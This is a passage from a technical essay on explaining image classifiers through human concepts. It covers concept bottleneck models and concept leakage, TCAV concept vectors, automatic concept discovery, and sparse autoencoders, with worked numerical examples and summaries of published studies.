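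The stages can also learn separately. In sequential training, g learns to predict the concepts, and f then learns to decide from g's predictions. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels, so it receives g's mistaken predictions only when the model is in use.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on two image collections. For CUB, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, they used 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts. The other has 36,369 knee X-rays. The task there was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

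| Training | Wrong bird species (%) | Wrong bird concepts (%) | Typical error in arthritis grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0 | 3.4 | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3 | 3.4 | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9 | 3.1 | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5 | – | 0.441 |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not hurt performance, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. Radiologists use these ten concepts to assign the grade, so the list contains most of the information needed to predict it. A bird's species depends on more than the 112 listed attributes, and there the bottleneck lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points.

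The concepts also helped somewhat when backgrounds were misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds and the joint model 48%. Several species share each concept, so a forest path predicts "black wing" less reliably than it predicts one species of cuckoo.

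### Correcting a concept

Suppose a model decides whether a bird is a goldfinch from two concepts:

score = 2 × black wing + 3 × yellow breast − 2.5,

with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−score)). In a badly lit photograph, the first stage gives "black wing" 0.9 and "yellow breast" 0.2. The score is 1.8 + 0.6 − 2.5 = −0.1 and the probability is about 0.48, so the model narrowly rejects the goldfinch. An expert who can see that the breast is yellow changes 0.2 to 1. The score rises to 2.3 and the probability to about 0.91.

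She doesn't need to know what a goldfinch looks like to do this. She can also predict what the change will do, as Weld and Bansal's test of understanding requires.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the predicted concept values with the recorded labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error in the predicted grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model improved most when all ten were corrected, because its second stage had been trained on true values. But a joint model with a λ of only 0.01 became slightly worse when its concept values were corrected.

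People are less thorough than a simulation. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, had 705 participants either sort emails into legitimate and fraudulent or tell two species of sparrow apart. The model used six concepts for each task and correctly classified 80% of the items shown. The table gives the participants' accuracy.

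| What participants saw | Emails (%) | Sparrows (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 76 | 73 |
| The model's answer | 81 | 79 |
| The answer and the concepts | 83 | 82 |
| The answer and concepts they could change | 83 | 83 |

The three groups with a model did not differ reliably on either task. With the sparrows, participants changed 33% of the wrong concepts and only 5% of the right ones, so they used the corrections sensibly. With the emails, where a concept like "time pressure" is partly a matter of opinion, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, and changing concepts didn't improve accuracy.

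About a third of those who could change concepts never did. Excluding them, accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, only just reliably better than the 79% scored by people who saw only the answer. The people who made corrections may have been more careful than the rest. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out the inactive participants made no difference with the emails, which is some evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out. The researchers had also chosen photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand, so the result is close to a best case.

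People can also use corrections to explore the model. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), only about half of the experts' changes fixed errors, and the experts made fewer changes over time. According to the study, this suggests that they had learned how the model behaves.

### How the answer leaks into the concepts

A correction helps only if the second stage uses the "black wing" value as a measure of whether the wing is black. Suppose goldfinches and some other species both have black wings. The true concept can't separate them, but a jointly trained first stage might give "black wing" 0.95 for goldfinches and 0.6 for the others. Both values count as "yes", so the concept looks perfectly accurate. The second stage can then use the rule 10 × black wing − 8, which gives a goldfinch probability of 0.82 for goldfinches and 0.12 for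 the others.

An expert looking at one of the others might see that its wing is plainly black and raise the concept's value from 0.6 to 1. The probability of "goldfinch" then rises to 0.88, so her correct change makes the answer worse. Researchers call this concept leakage, which means that the predicted value of a concept carries information about the answer that the concept itself does not.

Joint training encourages leakage, but leakage can also occur when the stages are trained separately. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a first stage to recognise handwritten fours and fives, then a second stage to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two predictions. The data for the odd-even task contained no fours or fives, so the true concepts were always "no" and should have allowed only 50% accuracy. The model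 reached 69% because the first stage's predictions still reflected how much each digit resembled a four or a five, which gave the second stage information about which digit it was.

There are several ways to detect leakage. One is to compare the model's accuracy with the best that anyone could achieve from the true concepts, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the surplus. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it for each concept:

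CTLⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉⱼ; y) − I(cⱼ; y)] / H(y)).

Here ĉⱼ is the predicted value and cⱼ is the true one. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If goldfinches and the other species are equally common, H(y) is one bit. The true value of "black wing" provides none of that bit and the leaky predicted value provides all of it, so the score is 1, the maximum. A companion score measures how much information the concepts contain about one another.

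Even perfect accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple shapes, and both predicted the concepts and answers perfectly. When the predicted concepts were replaced with the true ones, one model lost no accuracy, but the other ended 67 percentage points below what a second stage can achieve from true concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

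A low leakage score doesn't prove that the concepts drive the decision. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one type of model scored almost zero because it predicted the answer from the image and hardly needed its concepts.

### An audit of the bird models

CUB makes leakage easy to overlook. Its original labels record what one worker saw in each photograph. Koh and colleagues considered these labels too noisy and replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of crows show black wings, every photograph of a crow is labelled "black wing", even when the wings are out of sight. A network can therefore get all 112 concepts right by recognising the species and predicting the labels that its photographs share.

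Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the workers' labels and the voted labels agree only 82% of the time. Worker error explains some of the disagreement, but a model that matches the voted labels 95% of the time is probably predicting many features that it can't detect in the image.

They then trained classifiers on the workers' labels, without the photographs. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds. A joint bottleneck model trained on the same kind of labels reached 58%, and one trained on the voted labels reached 73%. The comparison isn't exact, because a photograph can show shades of colour that a noisy yes-or-no label leaves out. Even so, the gap is large enough to justify investigating where the rest of the accuracy comes from.

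In one popular variant, the concept embedding model, much of the information behind a decision bypasses the concept scores. The model gives each concept two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and blends them in proportion to the concept's score. The second stage uses the blend, which can hold a lot of information besides the concept. These models identified 77% of the birds with voted labels and 68% with the workers' labels. When Saralajew and colleagues tried to identify the species from the displayed scores alone, they got 70% and 52%.

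They also blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. The concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a blur in a random place would have caused about half of that drop. The blur still changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, though an expert watching the scores would have seen almost no change.

### What the remedies cost

The usual advice is to train the stages separately and pass on only a yes or no for each concept, which removes graded values like the 0.95 and the 0.6 in the goldfinch example. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this with concepts unrelated to the answer. Accuracy stayed high with graded values but fell to about 50% with yes-or-no values, as it should when the concepts are irrelevant. The method also lowers accuracy on real tasks. Koh and colleagues' independent bird model, which comes close to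 this method, had an error rate about four percentage points higher than the joint model's.

Firm yes-or-no values help less when every bird of a species has the same labels, because the 112 answers together can then identify the species. With voted labels, the accuracy that Saralajew and colleagues could recover from the joint model's scores fell by less than one point when the scores were rounded.

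Developers can also raise λ. Parisini and colleagues found that this reduces leakage but never eliminates it, and that when λ is above about 10, the model often fails to learn the task properly.

A more drastic remedy is to restrict each unit to a small part of the image. Saralajew and colleagues built a model in which every feature depends only on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so the score for "yellow breast" can't depend on the whole bird. Accuracy at predicting species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, and concept accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. Letting the answer influence the concepts again raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 71%.

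Even the small patches did not make the units represent the concepts they were named after. With voted labels, the strongest response for a head concept fell near the head 80% of the time, but the strongest response for a body concept fell near the body only 18% of the time. The model relied mostly on the head, which is a good clue to the species and therefore to every label listed for that species. Labels for individual photographs gave more balanced results, 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, though tails and legs remained below 10%. The labels therefore matter at least as much as the architecture, although better labels cost money.

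*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes less drastic remedies that keep yes-or-no concept values but model how concepts occur together, so that correcting one concept can update the others. These remedies recover some of the information that is lost when a model treats each yes-or-no concept independently.

### Lists written by language models

Labelling 112 concepts in thousands of photographs is expensive, so many newer systems automate it. A language model takes the class names and lists phrases describing what each class looks like. A vision-language model such as CLIP then scores how well each phrase fits each photograph. These scores replace the human labels, and the rest of the training is much the same.

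*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) takes its candidate concepts from inside a trained network. It merges concept names that mean nearly the same thing, then shows a model 25 pictures at a time and asks which contain a given concept. The final classifier uses only a few concepts for each class so that people can follow its decisions.

In such a system, the name on a unit is only as accurate as the automatic labels. If CLIP gives "yellow breast" a high score for anything that looks like a goldfinch, the unit will learn to detect goldfinches. Saralajew and colleagues cite a test in which Jeon and colleagues deleted the region that a concept refers to, and the concept scores in these automatically labelled models kept 87% to 90% of their value. If a "yellow breast" unit hardly responds when the breast is removed, it is probably detecting something else.

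*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one photograph that the model wrongly labeled "barbershop" because its unit for "a sign that says barbershop" was strongly active, although no such sign was visible. Setting the unit to zero corrected the answer. This helps someone checking that photograph, but the unit may well respond to barbershops in general. If so, its name will mislead people on the many photographs where the answer is right.

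The same study raises the units for concepts present in a picture and checks whether accuracy improves. It then repeats the test with the links between names and units shuffled, raising the same number of units, which is a control more researchers should use. If the shuffled version helped as much, the improvement would not depend on what the concepts mean.

Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, drop the fixed list of concepts. A multimodal model describes each picture in ordinary sentences, and a classifier decides from that text alone. They say this prevents leakage by design, because the classifier receives only words. But a captioning model that recognises a goldfinch could write "yellow breast" because goldfinches usually have one. A reader could then see all the text the classifier used without knowing whether it describes the picture.

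### Concepts that nobody listed

A fixed list of concepts contains only those someone thought to name. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that a model can't reliably recognise reptiles if its list omits scales. He argues that generating lists automatically doesn't solve this, because models built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, and because specialised fields have concepts that language models know little about. Parisini and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that describe a local biopsy, although the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model picks up some trace of the spread from its data, its value for "tumour grade" may carry that information without users knowing.

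Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is necessary, and that it is benign if the model stays accurate and corrections still help. A common way to allow it is a side channel, a set of unnamed units that pass extra information to the second stage. This is meant to let the named units represent only the concepts they are named for.

This hope is only partly justified. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task that depended on three unrelated concepts, labelled two of them and left one unit free for the third. The free unit did not consistently learn the missing concept, and the labelled units still carried information about it. Koh and colleagues had already warned that the side channel may contain its own version of "yellow breast", which the expert's correction doesn't change.

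Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured the harm on CUB, using 80 lists of 50 concepts and a side channel. With ordinary training, correcting all 50 concepts made predictions worse on average, and the harm was greater for lists that left out more of what matters. Espinosa Zarlenga's remedy, training the model to do well when every concept has its true value, removed the harm from correcting all 50.

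But an expert will correct three or four concepts, not 50. When Verghese and colleagues corrected the concepts one by one in random order, 91% of the orders passed through a point at which the predictions were worse than with no correction at all. Their own remedy adds a penalty for every step that makes things worse:

average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it).

This brought the share of harmful orders down to 51% and the average size of the worst harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%, although the concept predictions were slightly less accurate than with ordinary training. The average harms are small, and the 51% includes orders with only a trivial setback. Still, half of the orders contain a step that makes the model's predictions worse on average, which isn't very reassuring for an expert with a single patient.

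The other reply is to add the missing concepts later. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest checking for leakage. If graded values predict the answer much better than firm ones, the list probably lacks something, and experts can look for it or split an existing concept into more useful parts. Koh and colleagues mention earlier work in which crowdworkers compared pairs of examples and proposed concepts that distinguished them. Cagliyan and colleagues search their trained text classifier for the words it relies on.

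Adding a new concept requires labeling old pictures and at least some retraining. An expert can then correct it like any other concept, which she can't do with an unnamed unit. Someone still has to notice the property and find a word for it. When no word exists, people may first have to learn the concept from examples.

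## Finding human concepts inside a trained network

Most networks that people want to understand have no layer of named concepts, and retraining a large one to add such a layer is expensive. Researchers can instead look for concepts in a trained network's existing representations. They may start with a concept they have in mind, or have an algorithm propose candidates and then check whether people recognise them.

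### A direction for "striped"

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a simple way to find out. The analyst collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and runs both sets through the network. Thirty pictures of a concept can be enough. At a chosen layer, she fits a linear classifier, which finds a flat boundary between the representations of the striped and random pictures. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

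She then tests whether moving a zebra picture's representation slightly in this direction raises the network's score for "zebra". Let f(x) be the picture's representation, h the function by which the later layers turn it into the zebra score, and v the concept vector, scaled to length one. The effect of a tiny step is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

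If the representation had only two numbers, v might be (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient ∇h for one picture might be (2, −1). The derivative is then 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so a step of length 0.01 towards "striped" raises the zebra score by about 0.01.

The TCAV score (from "testing with concept activation vectors") is the fraction of a class's pictures for which the derivative is positive. If the derivative is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.8. The score does not depend on the derivative's size, so 80 tiny positive derivatives count as much as 80 large ones.

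A score of 0.8 may still be meaningless. Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector, and zebra pictures are similar enough that a direction that raises the zebra score for one often raises it for most. In the last layer of many classifiers, h is linear, so the gradient is the same for every picture and almost any direction scores exactly 0 or 1, whatever it represents. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector, typically 500 times, against new random pictures and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. Yeh and colleagues describe the requirement as scoring significantly differently from "concepts" made of random examples. In one layer of an image classifier, "dotted" seemed important for zebras until this test ruled it out.

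Kim and colleagues also used the captioned photographs of cabs and cucumbers to check TCAV against a known answer. They trained four networks, varying how often the caption was wrong, and tested each on photographs without captions. Only a network that had learned to recognise the object should do well on these. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the object rose with it. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the object, and the TCAV scores matched this.

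In a medical test, TCAV scores pointed to an error that a doctor could recognise. The network graded diabetic damage to the retina from 0 to 4, and it often graded mild cases as moderate. For mild cases, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight.

However, a concept vector's meaning depends on the examples used to make it. Kim and colleagues made one from pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, so the "CEO" vector at least partly represented suits.

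A high TCAV score also doesn't show that the concept accounts for much of the decision. Yeh and colleagues measure this with a completeness score for a whole set of concepts:

η = (a_c − a_r) / (a_f − a_r).

Here a_f is the network's accuracy, a_r is the accuracy of guessing, and a_c is the best possible accuracy when the concept scores replace the full representation. If the network is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 10% of the time and the concept scores allow 50%, completeness is 40/80 = 0.5. If completeness is low, the analyst should probably look for more concepts.

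### Concepts from the network's own groupings

An analyst can test only the concepts she thinks of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces ACE, a method that proposes concepts automatically. ACE cuts pictures of one class into pieces at three scales, so that some pieces show a patch of texture and others a whole object. It resizes each piece to the network's input size, runs it through the network, and clusters pieces with similar representations. It then discards pieces that fit their cluster poorly. Each cluster is a candidate concept with its own examples, and ACE can compute a TCAV score for it.

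In tests on 100 ImageNet classes, many of the high-scoring clusters made sense. For police vans, the lettering on the van mattered but the asphalt did not. For basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training pictures they checked, so the network had learned a real regularity, though probably not the one its developers would have chosen.

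They also pasted pieces from a class's four most important clusters at random positions on a blank picture. For 20 of the classes, the network labeled more than 80% of the collages correctly. This is good evidence that the clusters contain what the network needs to recognize those classes, and further evidence that it doesn't need the parts to be in their usual arrangement.

ACE can only find concepts that fit inside a piece of a picture. It cannot isolate symmetry, for instance, or a lizard being the same colour as the branch it sits on. It also puts each piece in only one cluster, even though a patch of lizard skin can be both green and scaly.

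Matrix factorisation lets a piece belong to several concepts. The representations form a table A with one row per piece, and the method looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

A ≈ UV, with no negative entries in U or V.

Each row of V is the direction of one concept, and each row of U lists how much of every concept a piece contains. The lizard skin might be 0.7 of "green" plus 0.9 of "scaly". Clustering is the special case in which each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. *CRAFT* (2023) factorises crops from the pictures a classifier assigns to one class, and it can split a concept into finer ones by repeating the process at an earlier layer.

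### Sparse autoencoders

ACE and CRAFT look for a small number of concepts in one class at a time. Many units in a network respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't simply go through the units and match each one to a single concept. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. This works fairly well if only a few of the features are present at once.

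For example, a layer with two units might encode "scales" as the direction (1, 0), "snow" as (0, 1) and "lettering" as (0.71, 0.71). One unit then responds to scales and lettering, and the other to snow and lettering, so only the three directions have simple names.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such directions without being told what they are. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, give the usual form. The encoder turns a representation x into a long list of feature activations z, and the decoder rebuilds x from them:

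z = σ(W_encᵀ(x − b)) and x̂ = W_decᵀz + b.

In the simplest version, σ sets negative values to zero. Each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and b is a learned offset. Training makes the average of the following loss as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activation, so most entries of z end up at zero. Researchers usually fix the length of the directions, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the directions to compensate.

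With the three directions above, the representation (1, 1) has two exact descriptions. It could be scales and snow at 1 each, for a total activation of 2, or lettering alone at 1.41. The penalty is lower for lettering alone, which is usually the right answer if scales and snow rarely occur together. But a photograph of a lizard in the snow would be described as lettering.

Some newer versions replace the penalty with a firm limit. A TopK SAE, for instance, keeps only the K largest activations for each input.

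Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied an SAE to a classifier of 70 aircraft families. The classifier represents each of 49 positions in a picture with 768 numbers. The SAE rewrites these in terms of 8,192 possible features and reproduces 99.8% of the variation in the original numbers. One feature responds mainly to the windows of commercial airliners and another to those of business jets. A third responds mainly to rear landing gear but also to the area around the engines, and its strongest examples all show Boeing 737s. So an SAE can reproduce almost all the variation in a representation and still have features that mix several properties.

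SAEs can also split a concept that people treat as one. Many features may each cover part of it, or a general feature may have gaps that more specific features fill. For example, a "bird" feature might stay inactive on owls because the SAE has a separate owl feature. Someone who checked only the "bird" feature would then wrongly conclude that the network had not detected a bird.

### Matching features to human labels

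Klotz and colleagues measured how well SAE features match concepts that people have labelled. They trained four kinds of SAE on the representations of CLIP and DINOv2, with 128 to 4,096 features per SAE. The pictures came from CUB, which has labels for 312 attributes of birds, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object.

They count a feature as active on a picture if its value is above zero, and they score matches by F1. Suppose 20 of 100 pictures show a horse, and a feature is active on 25 pictures, 15 of which show a horse. Its precision is 15/25 = 0.6 and its recall is 15/20 = 0.75, so

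F1 = 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67.

Since an SAE may split a concept across several features, they also let a small group of features stand for it, and treat the group as active when any member is. Their method picks the feature that best fits the labels, sets aside the labelled pictures it covers, and repeats this on the rest until the score stops improving. This can combine a feature for ridden horses and another for grazing ones into "horse". It can't combine a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies into "striped belly", Klotz and colleagues' example of a split concept, because that requires both features to be active at once. The group would also be active for a spotted belly.

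An SAE with random, untrained weights scores higher the more features it has, because some of them will fit the labels by chance. The researchers therefore subtract the untrained SAE's score. For one kind of SAE on COCO, groups of up to ten features scored 0.34 above the untrained baseline with a dictionary of 256 features, and 0.40 above it with 2,048. Scores on the bird attributes were lower.

All the SAEs scored well below linear classifiers trained with labels to recognize each concept from the same representations. So CLIP and DINOv2 encode these concepts much better than the SAE features suggest.

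Individual mistakes reveal problems that such scores can hide. In one SAE, the feature that best matched "sports ball" was one for which the four pictures that activated it most strongly all showed tennis, whether or not a ball was visible. The feature matched to "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds, including several that were orange underneath. Some errors were in the labels. For example, the feature matched to "striped breast" picked out a bird that clearly had a striped breast but was labelled as not having one.

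A feature could match a label only because of the background, so Klotz and colleagues also used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one thing. In 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, they changed a single attribute, such as turning a solid belly into a striped one. In 2,534 pairs of COCO scenes, they removed one kind of object. They checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected. If the features for the added attribute switched on in 60% of pairs and those for the removed attribute switched off in 50%, the score would be 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, out of a maximum of 2.

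Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on this test, and trained ones scored clearly higher. But a better match with the labels didn't always mean a better response to the edits. For TopK SAEs on CLIP's representations of birds, the match improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

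Klotz and colleagues also looked at the attributes that an edit was supposed to leave alone. The features matched to these attributes changed state 21% of the time for birds and 12% of the time for scenes. They consider these rates low. I find 21% rather high for features that are supposed to stand for something other than the edited attribute, although some of the edits probably changed more than intended.

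Measures that don't use human labels are a poor substitute. One of them, which checks whether pictures keep the same neighbours after the SAE has processed them, was higher for an untrained SAE than for trained ones. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared seven measures across 27 combinations of SAE, network and image collection. Only three of the 21 pairs of measures correlated strongly, and two of those correlated in the opposite direction from expected.

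All 27 SAEs reconstructed the representations well, explaining at least 89% of the variance. But when a language model used short descriptions of the features to predict where they were active, the average correlation between its predictions and the real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The test may be partly responsible for the low correlations, since the model was given only captions of coarse image patches. Nine of the SAEs also had about half of their features active at a time, so they were barely sparse. The study is therefore better evidence against relying on reconstruction quality than against SAEs in general.

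### A different dictionary each time

If SAE features are the network's own features, training a second SAE on the same data should find them again. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. In a large SAE trained on a language model, only about 30% of the features were shared between runs.

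They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a close counterpart in the other SAE. But two features with the same direction can still be active on different parts of a picture. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what the features do. Li removed a feature from a vision network's representation, separately removed its closest match from another SAE, and recorded how each removal changed the network's output. If δ is the change from the original feature and δ′ the change from its match, the error is

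Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

summed over 500 pictures. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A match whose effect has the right direction but half the size just passes. The table shows the results for five SAEs in each row, with 128 features sampled from each.

| Network and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Features that passed with all four other SAEs, of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
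| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 50 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 |

None of 3,200 pairs passed in any row when the second SAE had random directions, so the matches that passed are not due to chance. But between 30% and 88% of the features had no match with the same effect. Splitting explains little of this. When Li replaced a feature with a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE, the combination passed only slightly more often than the single match.

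Smaller dictionaries may be more stable. At DINOv2's layer 11, which Li had used to develop the test, 41% of pairs passed with 6,144 features and 70% passed with 3,072. These SAEs learned from only 4,000 pictures, so more data might also help.

One response is to constrain the directions an SAE can learn. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) builds each direction from a weighted average of real representations, which keeps it close to the data and makes separate runs agree more. Li reports that Brzozowski and Chung have since traced this stability to how the SAEs are initialised and to the measure used to score it, so the constraint itself may explain less of it.

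Another response is that researchers should look for stability in subspaces. Li cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which whole subspaces reappear between runs even though single features do not. This resembles the earlier example in which "animal" and "green" could rotate into two other features without changing any similarity. Different runs' SAEs would then capture the same information, but that wouldn't help someone who wants to name a single direction and use it in an explanation.

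A feature's stability across runs would not establish what it means either. Every run could find the same feature for tennis scenes, and it would still be wrong to label it "sports ball".

### When the concept is already known

An analyst who has examples of a concept may do better with a concept vector than with an SAE. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared the two approaches on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to a language model.

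A linear classifier trained on the model's ordinary representations was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts missing from its training data. The best single SAE feature did much worse. A classifier that used about twenty SAE features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on new ones. A linear classifier trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on the new kinds, which suggests the SAE had lost useful information. As a result, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

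Defenders of SAEs can reply that this test supplied the concept and the labelled examples, whereas the main reason to use an SAE is to find features nobody has thought of. The DeepMind team itself kept SAEs among its tools. I think the reply is fair, but success is harder to establish for such features because there are no labels to check them against. The study by Klotz and colleagues did have labels, and linear classifiers did better than SAEs there too.

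Concept vectors can also help with concepts that nobody has named. Researchers have extracted such concepts from a chess program to teach to strong players.

### A concept can be present but unused

A linear classifier that detects "green" in a representation shows that the information is there, but not that later layers use it. Suppose a layer has one unit for "animal", a, and one for "green", g, and the rest of the network computes the lizard score as 3a. An analyst can read g perfectly, but changing g never affects the score.

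TCAV is meant to detect this, because it measures the effect on the score. The gradient here is (3, 0), so the score's derivative is zero along a concept vector that points exactly in the direction g. But if most of the analyst's green examples are frogs and lizards, her classifier may learn the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead. The derivative is then 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 for every picture, and "green" gets the maximum TCAV score of 1 in a network whose score doesn't depend on colour. Refitting the vector against new random pictures won't reveal the mistake, because the green examples stay the same.

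A more direct test is to remove the feature and see whether the answer changes. Sharma encodes the aircraft classifier's representation with the SAE, sets one feature to zero, decodes the result and runs the rest of the classifier on it. This test needs two controls. Suppressing a random feature shows how much removing any feature changes the answer, and decoding with every feature in place shows how much reconstruction error changes it. Li avoids the reconstruction error by subtracting only the feature's contribution from the original representation.

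Removing one feature at a time can also miss features that the network uses. Suppose the lizard score is the larger of two feature values, "scales" and "long tail", and both equal 1. Removing either feature leaves the score at 1, so both look unused, but removing both lowers it to 0. Sharma finds that the evidence for an aircraft's identity is often spread over several features and regions, so researchers probably need to test groups of features as well as single ones.

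Removing a feature tests whether the output depends on it, but not whether it has the right name. If a feature called "sports ball" really responds to tennis scenes, removing it may change the network's answer, but the explanation "because there is a ball" will still be false. Klotz and colleagues use edited pictures to check whether the feature changes when the concept does, but this doesn't test whether any later layer uses the feature. To say that a network chose "zebra" because of the stripes, we need evidence that the feature responds to stripes and that the answer depends on the feature.

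Removing a feature may also create a representation that no real picture would produce. The later layers may then respond strangely, and the change in output would be poor evidence of how they normally work. A test on the picture itself is therefore a useful complement to Sharma. It blurs the patch where a feature is most active and compares the effect with that of blurring a random patch. If blurring the landing gear and suppressing its feature both lower the score for the same aircraft by more than their controls do, the drop is much less likely to be a strange reaction to one of the two methods.

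## Describing a network's features in words

Removing a feature can show that a network's answer depends on it, but someone still has to describe what the feature responds to. Doing this by hand is slow because a single sparse autoencoder can produce thousands of features. Researchers first automated the work by matching features to a list of concepts, and later had language models write a label for each feature. The newest systems describe a whole representation in a few sentences.

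### One label per feature

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares where a unit is active in a picture with where annotators have marked a concept. For unit k and concept c, the overlap is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

Here M_k(x) is the set of pixels in picture x where the unit's activation is above a high threshold, and L_c(x) is the set that annotators marked as the concept. Both sums run over all the pictures. (IoU stands for "intersection over union".)

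Suppose a unit is active on 40 pixels of a lizard photograph, the annotators marked 50 pixels as lizard, and the two sets share 30 pixels. In a second photograph, which has no lizard, the unit is active on 20 pixels. Across both photographs, the intersection is 30 and the union is 60 + 20 = 80, so the score is 30/80 = 0.375. The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest score, if that score is above a set minimum.

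*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method can find only the concepts on the annotators' list. The method also labels individual units, which often respond to several unrelated things.

With language models, researchers no longer needed a predefined list of labels. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI gave a language model the passages that most strongly activated a unit in GPT-2, an older language model, and had it write a label. They scored the label by how well it predicted the unit's activity on other text. Researchers later applied the same approach to SAE features.

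A label can fit a feature's strongest examples and fail on the rest. Suppose a vision feature has these activations on eight photographs:

| Photographs | Activations | "Lizard" predicts | "Branch" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lizards on branches | 10, 9, 8 | Active | Active |
| Three bare branches | 6, 5, 4 | Inactive | Active |
| Two lizards on sand | 0, 0 | Active | Inactive |

A model shown only the top three photographs may well write "lizard". If we count "active" as 1 and "inactive" as 0, the predictions from "lizard" have a correlation of 0.05 with the eight activations, compared with 0.85 for "branch". A test on the strongest examples and some random photographs could easily miss the mistake, since few random photographs show a bare branch or a lizard on sand.

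A label that predicts well may still be wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that Bills and colleagues recognised this problem with their own score, which can't distinguish what a unit responds to from something that merely occurs alongside it. If every lizard in the test set sat on a branch and every branch held a lizard, the labels "lizard" and "branch" would score the same, but one of them would fail on new photographs where the two appeared separately.

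Automatic labels still seem unreliable, judging by how poorly short descriptions predicted the activity of SAE features in the study by Chiaburu and colleagues.

### From an activation to text and back

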